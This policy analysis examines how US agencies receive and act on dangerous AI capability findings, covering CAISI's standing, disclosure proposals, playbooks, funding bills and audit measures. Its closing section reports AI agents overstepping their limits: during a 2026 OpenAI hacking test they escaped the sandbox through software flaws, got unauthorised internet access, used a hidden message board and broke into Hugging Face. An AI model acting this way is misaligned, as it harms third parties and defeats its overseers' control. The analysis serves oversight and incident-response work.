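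SolarWinds is weaker evidence for the Cyber Response Group. Egan and colleagues cite the breach as a case in which the Cyber Response Group set up a coordination group, but GAO credits the National Security Council and the participating agencies. The early speed came from CISA, which had a clear power to act and issued its most urgent order before the coordination group existed.

An AI group would also need a different reason to meet. FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive (PPD) 41*, a summary of the 2016 directive, defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that actually or imminently endangers systems or information. A laboratory result showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not fit that definition. If an AI group copied the cyber rules word for word, it might have no grounds to meet until someone had used the model to do harm.

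### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a more detailed plan in June 2024. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) revised the plan, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, through interviews with 66 experts. It adapts a practice from computer security in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The plan would apply this to dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI model that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also have good uses.

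The process starts with a finder, who could be the developer, an evaluator it hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder sends a report to a coordinator, preferably a government office. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report by a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues don't propose a specific deadline, but they cite a 2022 law that gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

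The coordinator then checks what kind of danger the report describes and how serious it is. CISA already sorts software flaws into levels from "Track" to "Act", and the plan would create a similar scale for AI capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to a severity score from 1 to 10, because a score can be subjective and doesn't always help people decide what to do.

Next, the coordinator would send the report to a working group for that type of danger. Every member would get it at once, so nobody would have to work out which agencies to contact. CISA might lead the group for cyberattacks, and the Energy Department might lead the one for nuclear weapons. The coordinator would take charge of any danger that no agency was responsible for, such as models that copy themselves without permission.

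Finally, the working group would confirm the finding and respond. Its members would include companies as well as agencies, because companies control some of the best defences. Firms that make DNA to order, for instance, could screen their orders better. If hundreds or thousands of people might die, responsibility would pass to the president and the National Security Council.

In one of the plan's two hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model is very good at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later carried out part of this scenario, but the company started the project without such a coordinator.

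In the other scenario, academic researchers find that an unreleased biology tool can design dangerous viruses. The coordinator tells a working group led by the Defense Department or the health department, and a military laboratory confirms the finding experimentally. The group then works on vaccines and DNA screening, and may ask the developer to restrict who can use the tool.

BIS is missing from the agencies named in this second story, although it has the only power that might apply to the model and can be used quickly. The working group can ask the developer for restrictions, but if the developer refuses, no member of the group can impose even a partial one. Anyone who adopts this plan should choose each group's members for their legal powers as well as their expertise.

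O'Brien and colleagues could not find an obvious agency to host the coordinator. BIS had experience receiving such reports, CISA ran a similar system for cyber threats, and the Energy Department had the national laboratories. The AI Safety Institute had AI expertise, and companies might have been less afraid to report to it because it wasn't a regulator. CAISI, its successor, seems the best choice today for the same reason, and because it already has testing agreements with the leading developers. It would need more staff, since the plan assumes about 15 people for 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

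The plan by O'Brien and colleagues sets deadlines for the companies that report but not for the agencies that receive the reports, so a working group could still leave a finding unanswered.

### What the government has built since 2024

The government has not created a general coordinator for dangerous capabilities, and the compulsory reporting that existed when O'Brien and colleagues wrote has ended.

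The government has built parts of the plan for cyber, through the NSA's threshold and the voluntary early access in Executive Order 14409. Brianna Rosen, a research director at IAPS, called the order's benchmarks and closer coordination with industry important steps towards a more systematic approach. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws, so what the government has built is close to the computer security practice that inspired the plan. It has built much less of the plan's adaptation of that practice to AI.

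### Playbooks

Egan and colleagues also want their working group to write policy playbooks. For each kind of AI risk, a playbook would list the powers the government could use and the steps for getting a warning to senior officials. It would cover the period before anyone is harmed, whereas an incident response playbook covers what to do during an attack. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may already be doing some of this work separately.

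A playbook could contain classified information and confidential legal advice. That would let government lawyers decide in advance whether, for example, foreigners' use of a hosted model counts as an export. Export lawyers disagree on that question, and deadlines like the 90 minutes officials gave Anthropic to respond in June 2026 leave little time to work through it.

A playbook entry for the pathogen finding might look like this. The deadlines are invented, and the example assumes an American model that is not yet public.

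| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | CAISSI | Phones named officials at BIS, the health department and the National Security Council |
| 12 hours | CAISSI | Tests whether public models give the same help, and sends a summary that leaves out the dangerous instructions |
| 24 hours | Health department | Judges whether the instructions would work |
| 24 hours | National Security Council staff | Ask the developer to delay the release |
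| 48 hours | BIS | Decides whether to restrict foreign access, and records its reasons |
| 48 hours, if BIS has not decided or another agency objects | Deputies Committee | Makes the decision |

Most of these steps are phone calls and short memos. The comparison with public models takes more work, but it could prevent a serious mistake. With a similar entry for jailbreaks, Amazon's report could have gone to CAISI for that comparison in June, before Lutnick signed the letter.

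The government can write playbooks reasonably fast. After the SolarWinds breach, President Biden ordered a standard set of cybersecurity playbooks in May 2021, and CISA published two that November, according to GAO. Keeping them current is harder, as the 2016 national cyber response plan shows. AI playbooks would go out of date sooner, so officials should rehearse them at least a few times a year. They would then quickly find out if a named official had left or a legal power had lapsed.

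### Reports to Congress

Egan and colleagues recommend that the working group report to Congress every quarter, or more often if the risks grow. Each report would describe AI progress, what agencies had done about the risks, which risks remained and what new powers the agencies needed. Congress could receive the sensitive parts in classified form, and outsiders could read an unclassified version. Having one group write the report would save each agency from writing its own.

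These reports would help most with problems that only Congress can fix, such as the lack of authority to keep a dangerous American model off the American market. A report that described a real model and explained why nobody could restrict it would make a much stronger case for a new law than a general warning.

Quarterly reports are too slow for urgent findings. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended between two reports. Egan and colleagues suggest that Congress could also require a more detailed report when a specific issue arises.

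Federal law already has a trigger of this kind for cybersecurity, and its record is mixed. An agency must tell Congress within seven days of concluding that it has had a "major incident." The SolarWinds attackers compromised nine federal agencies, but only five of 24 major agencies reported the breach this way. Part of the gap may be because some of the nine were not among the 24, or because a compromised agency judged that the harm fell below the legal standard. But each agency decided for itself whether it had suffered a major incident, and an agency may be reluctant to announce its own failure. For AI, a safer trigger would be something the agency can't reinterpret, such as CAISI sending a finding marked urgent.

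### Foresight offices and a national centre

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, is more concerned with spotting trends early. It argues that by 2022 a small team of analysts could have predicted the AI industry's current electricity shortage. It wants Congress to give this job to CAISI and the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the State Department created in 2025 to anticipate how adversaries will use new technology.

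CAISI would send a quarterly report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of some congressional committees. AI companies could give CAISI confidential forecasts. CAISI would also help decide what the intelligence agencies should look for abroad. For instance, if it found that a Chinese model had suddenly caught up, it could ask them to check whether the developer had smuggled in chips. The institute would give the State Department's bureau similar ways to influence other agencies.

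CAISI would also become a "front door" for companies that need government help. A developer that noticed a distillation attack could go to CAISI, which would bring in the intelligence agencies.

The electricity example makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the institute chose a trend that continued. Analysts who extrapolate trends also predict things that never happen. The reports could still be valuable, since an agency that expects a capability in a year can prepare for it. But recipients don't have to act on them, and the institute doesn't explain which of the two offices would lead if they disagreed.

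The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes the most ambitious design, which would expand CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+". By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could contact the national security adviser directly and put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary. In an emergency, the director could also convene the Deputies Committee or the cabinet-level Principals Committee.

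In June, this would have let CAISI's head tell the cabinet directly what its testers thought of Fable 5's safeguards, without waiting to be asked. A law can't make a president take the advice, but officials would find it much harder to claim they had never heard it.

The federation's centre would take at least 18 months to reach full strength, partly because it would need computers that can withstand attacks by foreign governments. Its director could call the cabinet together, which is unusual access for the head of a testing office. After several false alarms the cabinet would soon stop paying attention, so the centre would need a clear standard for what counts as an emergency. The memo leaves others to choose the response and, like most of these designs, gives them no deadline.

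### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency and working group (Egan and colleagues) | Hours or days, depending on how easily members can call a meeting | Members need clearances | One group for Congress to question, but no duty to explain decisions | No |
| Coordinated disclosure (O’Brien and colleagues) | Hours or days, depending on the number of reports | The coordinator collects only what it needs to sort reports | A record of who received each report | Yes, for mandatory reporting and legal protections |
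| Playbooks (Egan and colleagues) | Hours, once officials have written them | Can be classified | A named owner for each step, if the playbook specifies one | No |
| Reports to Congress (Egan and colleagues) | Up to three months without a trigger | Classified and public versions | Strong, because the reports leave the executive branch | Yes, to make them compulsory |
| Foresight offices (America First Policy Institute) | Quarterly | Classified annex | Some committee leaders get the reports | Only for permanent status and funding |
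| National centre (Federation of American Scientists) | Hours, but at least 18 months to build fully | Its own high-security computers | Annual reports to Congress and an outside review after three years | Yes |

These designs are compatible, and the best place to start is probably a working group with playbooks. The president could order both without Congress, and they directly address who must act. A president could abolish them just as easily, so Congress should write the most useful parts into law once officials have tried them.

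A working group without playbooks would be much less useful. Its members would know about the pathogen finding but would still have to argue about who was in charge while the release date approached.

### Bottlenecks, misfires and delays

An office that has to handle every finding can become a bottleneck. Companies that fear a penalty for staying silent may report everything, and O'Brien and colleagues point to the difficulties of the CyberTipline, a US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. They would prioritize reports from known experts and developers. More importantly, they treat the coordinator as a minimum, so a company could still phone a contact at the health department.

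OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. To prevent a bottleneck, a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline set by law.

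This would protect companies from a slow or understaffed tester, which is a reasonable concern, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. But the models that take longest to test may be the most worrying ones. Inside the government, if BIS misses the deadline for answering a finding, the question should instead go automatically to more senior officials, as in the playbook above.

Fixed triggers can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. GLM-5.2's two scores on the same test suggest that a model could cross a threshold just because the testers changed their setup. A model can also become dangerous through many small improvements, none of which sets off a trigger. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about this and wanted continuous monitoring.

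A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a meeting, and none of these designs would restrict a model automatically. Testers should also be able to call a meeting when something looks wrong but no trigger has gone off.

Coordination can also delay action, since each additional agency can ask for more time. The response to SolarWinds shows how to avoid this. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the software without waiting for the coordination group to meet, and the group followed. When Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws in March 2021, CISA again issued its order at once, 13 days before the coordination group first met.

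Acting first is easier to justify for CISA's orders than for a restriction on a popular model, because disconnecting a program for a few days inconveniences the agencies that use it, whereas the June letter cut off everyone's access to two models.

An agency could still act alone in an emergency, but its restriction would expire unless the working group agreed to extend it. With a seven-day limit, the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have ended on 19 June unless other agencies had seen a good reason to keep them.

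## Who the testing centre answers to, and what it may publish

All of these designs depend on CAISI to find a danger or to check someone else's warning about one. Officials can still ignore its findings, and how easily they can do so depends on the centre's standing. A BIS official has good reason to read a report closely if the centre's director will be at a White House meeting about it the next morning, or if Congress has a copy. The official can ignore it with almost no consequences if the director is a temporary stand-in and nobody outside the government will ever see the report.

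Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But during 2026, White House officials took more control over who led it and what it published.

### The record of 2026

In April the White House forced Collin Burns out after four days as director, reportedly because of his past work at Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over about a week after the news broke, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

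In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its new testing agreements while they finished Executive Order 14409. In June, after the president signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, Hindustan Times reported.

The halt was partial. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out after it, and NIST has since published guidance on AI incidents and a draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad, but assessments of particular models do seem to have stopped after July. The government finalised the order's testing framework in August, which largely removed the reason officials had given for the halt.

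Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said the appointment was interim from the start. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors. Khanna also wrote in the letter that Fall resigned, and neither Reuters nor MeriTalk reported that Fall was forced out.

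NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director of the centre since then. Raman was assessing candidates for the permanent job in July, but it was still unfilled in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which leaves less time for telling other agencies what the testers have found.

By autumn the White House wanted a more direct connection to the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article doesn't say which office, and this matters because the National Cyber Director's office would probably be most interested in hacking, while the president's science office might pay more attention to biology.

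### Who wanted control of testing

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted security to count for more when the government evaluates models. The June order gave them much of what they wanted by assigning the classified cyber test to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Some officials saw the halt to CAISI's reports as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted still more say. Others were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

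There is a good case for giving the NSA a large role in testing for hacking ability, but a much weaker one for tests in biology and chemistry, where other agencies know more.

OpenAI sided with CAISI. In June the company called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the sophistication of CAISI's testing. OpenAI probably also finds it easier to work with a civilian centre that has no power to block anything. Analysts told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose article Hindustan Times carried, that developers might have to change their release plans if security officials could judge a model risky and slow its release.

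David Sacks, the president's adviser, was less concerned about which office ran the tests, and warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of models under any of them. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for terms that suited the industry, according to Transformer.

The argument was about who should control the testing and how much it should slow companies down. None of these people is reported to have said that CAISI's tests were bad, so better tests alone would not have protected the centre.

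### Should the centre publish its findings?

Public reports avoid many of the obstacles that keep a finding from spreading within the government. A BIS official, a hospital's security chief and a congressional aide can all read one on the same morning without a clearance, and the testers don't have to guess who will want the information.

Outsiders can also check published work. Critics could dispute CAISI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models because CAISI had explained its method. Readers know about GLM-5.2's two scores on the same hacking test only because both reports are public. If both had been secret, an official might have relied on one score without learning about the other.

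Publication also has some support in the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June about the reported halt. In the letter, which his office published, he argued that CAISI's reports help outside researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two offices to work together, with CAISI publishing its research "to the extent possible".

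Secrecy has some important benefits. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show attackers which techniques to try before anyone has fixed the vulnerable software. Companies might also stop lending CAISI their unreleased models if they expected to read about their weaknesses in the news.

These reasons apply mostly to unreleased American models. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, and its developer has no agreement with CAISI that publication could endanger. CAISI can leave the most dangerous techniques out of a report on such a model and still tell a hospital not to use it.

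Khanna's letter concerns even less sensitive results. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Khanna cites reporting that CAISI has stopped including such results. Their absence from the Kimi K3 report doesn't prove this, because that report covered only cyber capability. If officials have decided to withhold these results, it's hard to see whom withholding them would protect.

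For sensitive findings, the centre could publish an unclassified summary and put the rest in a classified annex. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democrats asked the administration to use this format to explain how it decides to restrict a model. For a model that helps with pathogens, the summary could state how much more help the model gave than earlier ones, how confident the testers were and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The test questions and answers would stay in the annex. The centre could also delay the summary until the developer had strengthened the safeguards.

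An official who wanted to hide a finding could make the summary too vague to be useful. Congress would need access to the annex to notice. Even when the centre can't publish any part of a result, it could usually publish the model's name and the test date. Outsiders still have to rely on press reports to work out whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the June controls.

### Closer to the White House

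The centre was never independent of the president, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The informal arrangement changes how many people stand between the testers and the president's staff.

Fewer layers between CAISI and senior officials could help. Bessent, Sacks and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles all had more influence over the Anthropic decision in June than CAISI did. If the testers had been speaking to one of their offices every week, someone might have asked what CAISI thought before Lutnick signed the letter. Some people also hope that closeness will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though the money is less certain because Congress sets the budget and the White House can mostly only ask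 for more.

Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Suppose the centre finds that a model from a company the White House likes can help make a pathogen. A White House official could ask the centre's staff to call the result "preliminary" and run more tests, and BIS might not hear about the result until after the model's release.

Officials could also push for a harsher finding than the evidence supports. The administration feuded with Anthropic for much of 2026, and the centre's staff had seen what happened to Burns, so they had reason to be wary of praising Anthropic's models. That doesn't seem to have stopped them, if Anthropic accurately reported their favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards.

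The halt to publication makes both kinds of pressure harder to detect. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain decisions that matter this much to the public, and that they aren't doing so. If the reports are secret, Congress can't compare what the testers wrote with what the White House says they found.

An informal arrangement is also a poor way to get the benefits, because it gives the staff no right to attend meetings and may leave no record of what the White House asked them to change. The centre would do better with a written right to be heard and a rule that it sends urgent findings simultaneously to the White House and to the agencies that can act on them, such as BIS. Nobody could then quietly soften a finding, because those agencies would already have the original.

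### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lacks regulatory powers, but it seems to have much more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, as interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend against cyberattacks, and its findings inform regulators' work.

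AISI is also much bigger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, while Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ mainly because Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides CAISI each year. Transformer counts $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

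The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September 2026. Unless the centre has found other money since, the ratio of eight is now the better guide.

Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI's larger staff finds more, but CAISI may have reported problems privately, and both companies said in 2025 that its work had helped them find vulnerabilities.

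Leung's two jobs give the institute direct access to the prime minister, and it has kept publishing, including the joint report on Kimi K3. An institute can therefore be close to the head of government without being secretive. CAISSI would find this harder to copy, partly because the American government works differently. The arrangement would also depend on the president wanting the centre's advice, whoever held the equivalent job.

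### How much money the centre needs

| Amount per year | Where the figure comes from | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | The centre's basic budget |
| $15 million | The appropriation and half the loan | What the centre had in 2026 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | Slightly more than its present work |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" version | Basic tests and standards |
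| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | Faster testing, and more evaluation of Chinese models |
| $59.2 million | Egan and colleagues | A centre that leads the government's work on AI risks |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" version | Everything the AI Action Plan asks of the centre |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | Its present work and the licensing of outside auditors |

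The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published its estimates in May 2026. It listed the tasks the government had given CAISI and estimated the staff and computing power each would need, assuming a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. Building tests and standards would cost $24.6 million and running the tests $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. Most of the rest would pay for support staff, contractors and computing.

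The White House prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how good models had become at hacking. IFP's limited version costs about the same and would have little capacity to tell the intelligence agencies what to look for. The $84 million is about the same as the actual budget of Britain's AISI. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget, but that comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government.

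The administration could find some money without Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Other agencies could also pay CAISSI to run tests for them, and they are more likely to read the answers to questions they have chosen and paid for. IFP considers this funding a stopgap that couldn't cover even the limited version.

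### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any process it convenes on AI policy. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and could publish evaluations at their own discretion. The centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and the law would expire after five years.

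A confidentiality clause in the bill's June text could undermine all of this. Information that a company gives the centre would be exempt from public records requests, which is reasonable, but the clause would also forbid any government body from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer lent the centre an unreleased model and the testers found that it could help make a pathogen, the developer could argue that BIS may not restrict the model because of that test. The government could reply that the test result is its own information, since the company provided only the model. It would be much better for Congress to settle this in the bill than to leave it to a court.

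The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by a vote it reports as 29–0. Members first adopted a new version of the text with what the committee calls conforming and technical changes, so the clause probably survived.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit, set at 15 in the June text, on how many technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules. Transformer explains that House rules held the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only authorise that spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate funding law.

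The more ambitious Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. The commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The centre would also license the independent organisations that audit large AI developers. That would give it a little power over companies for the first time, although developers wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

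The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, which most Democrats opposed. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills rather than introducing it as one. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte told Saxena that a combined version might get a vote in December.

That vote had not happened by 24 November, when *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The version it describes includes the $100 million figure. If they fail, sponsors will have to start again. Members of both parties support putting the centre into law, so its best chance this year may be as a separate bill without the provisions on state law.

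A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the main job to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and it would require developers to let the NSA test powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

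This would largely remove the gap between testing and acting, because companies would have to follow the tester's advice. But it would also put biological testing under an agency that specializes in other fields, and the public would probably learn even less about the results. The bill was with two House committees in November.

### Moving the centre out of NIST

The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments.

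The main argument for moving the centre out of Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department's laboratories could probably also handle a secret pathogen finding more easily. But companies trust the centre partly because NIST doesn't regulate them. A move could disrupt testing for months while staff waited for new clearances and computers. It would also take the centre further from BIS, although sharing a department with BIS didn't give CAISI much influence in June.

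Transformer doesn't expect the centre to leave NIST soon. A permanent director who is invited to the right meetings would help sooner than moving the centre would.

### Money or legal standing?

Legal standing probably matters more than funding for getting findings heard. CAISI could afford to test Fable 5 on its 2026 budget, but its results seem to have had little effect because nobody had to ask for them. It might have run better tests with $84 million and still been ignored.

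Money matters more in determining whether the centre produces a finding at all. A centre this small can't test every important model for every serious danger. IFP says officials get few briefings on AI because there aren't enough experts to give them, and a right to attend meetings is much less useful if the centre has nobody free to send. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

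A law wouldn't fully protect the centre either. The June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act doesn't require anyone to reply to the director's assessments. It also gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could have pushed Burns out just as quickly under the Act.

The president could address the most urgent problems without Congress by appointing a permanent director and ordering officials to include that person in any meeting about restricting a model. Congress could then make the arrangement last and fund more testers. But it should first rewrite the confidentiality clause, which might otherwise prevent officials at those meetings from using the director's findings.

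## How to tell whether the route works

Findings could go unread even with a permanent director and a better law. An auditor could check for this by following individual findings from the test to a decision. The auditor would need to know when the testers got each result, whom they told, and what the recipient decided and why.

### Four measures

**Time to first notice** runs from when testers first see a worrying result until someone at an agency with power to act hears about it. If it started only when the testers finished their report, a month of internal review would not count as a delay.

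**Time to decision** runs from that first notice until the agency decides what to do. A decision to do nothing counts if someone records it.

**The share of findings that get an answer** is the number that receive a reply with reasons, divided by the number sent. Automatic acknowledgements shouldn't count.

To find **the share of decisions that cite an assessment**, the auditor starts with the agencies' decisions, listing every restriction, order or warning they issued about an AI model, then counts how many relied on a named technical assessment. This reveals cases where an agency acted without consulting the testers, which wouldn't appear in the testers' own records. The June controls on Anthropic's models would score very well on speed, but the letter that imposed them cited no assessment.

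There may be only a few urgent findings a year, so percentages could be misleading. An auditor should read every file and report the slowest case as well as the typical one, because a typical delay of three days could hide a six-week delay for a finding about a pathogen.

### Where the days go

The numbers in this example are invented. CAISI's testers find that an unreleased American model can help someone make a pathogen. The developer plans to release the model on day 21.

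| Step | Days it takes | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Testers repeat the test | 4 | 4 |
| Lawyers check what the agreement with the developer allows | 9 | 13 |
| Testers write a version that BIS can read | 3 | 16 (first notice) |
| BIS looks for someone who can judge the finding | 8 | 24 |
| Testers compare the model with public ones | 2 | 26 |
| Health department judges whether the instructions would work | 3 | 29 |
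| BIS decides to restrict foreign access | 1 | 30 (decision) |

The time to first notice is 16 days and the time to decision is 14, so the restriction comes nine days after the release. More testers might halve the time it takes to repeat the test, but BIS would still decide on day 28.

The legal check and the search for an expert take 17 of the 30 days, and both could be shortened at little expense. If CAISSI and the developer had agreed in advance which agencies could receive an urgent finding, the legal check might take one day, and BIS would decide on day 22. If BIS had also named an expert in advance and cut its search to one day, it would decide on day 15, six days before the release.

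The comparison with public models is a bad place to save time, since it takes only two days and guards against a needless restriction.

### Exercises

An exercise can produce the same measurements before anyone has a real finding. The organisers give the testers an invented result and time what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, participants meet and talk through what they would do. This costs little and can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to lead. But because everyone is already in the room, it doesn't show whether a tester could reach them on a Sunday.

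A live drill tests whether the route works. The tester sends a message, clearly marked as an exercise, over the real classified network to whoever is on duty. The organisers can add complications, such as a BIS contact who left last month or a developer that refuses to delay its release.

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology companies, ran the government's first simulation of an AI attack in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts from American and foreign government offices and from companies met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. They practised sharing information about threats between government and industry. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, which drew on this exercise and another in September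 2024.

CISA did not disclose the June scenario, which is normal for such exercises. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether participants had to get a warning to an office that could restrict a model. CISA could keep future scenarios secret and still publish how long each step took.

Egan and colleagues ask for regular tabletop exercises that include nonprofits, government and companies, mainly to connect the people who would respond to an incident. To test the route for findings, some exercises should start earlier, with a laboratory result and no victims. Egan and colleagues also want the United States to discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

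### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability, and had turned some safeguards off. The models got out through unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied software to the test machines. They reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

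The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows what its staff learned and when.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting internet access they weren't allowed |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
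| 5 July | Responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, matched them to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

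So about eight weeks before the disclosure, OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, but it linked them to Hugging Face only the day before the disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives a similar account of the final week. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

The kind of event a reporting rule covers affects how early the duty to report begins. A duty to report harm to another company would have applied on 20 July, but a duty to report that agents had taken over internal systems could have applied on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

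The FBI was probably the first federal agency to learn of the break-in, from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Reuters' source said Hugging Face had called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI. At that point, neither the company nor the FBI knew that the intruder was an OpenAI agent.

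A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not say who had briefed Kratsios or when, so the briefing may have relied on OpenAI's public announcement.

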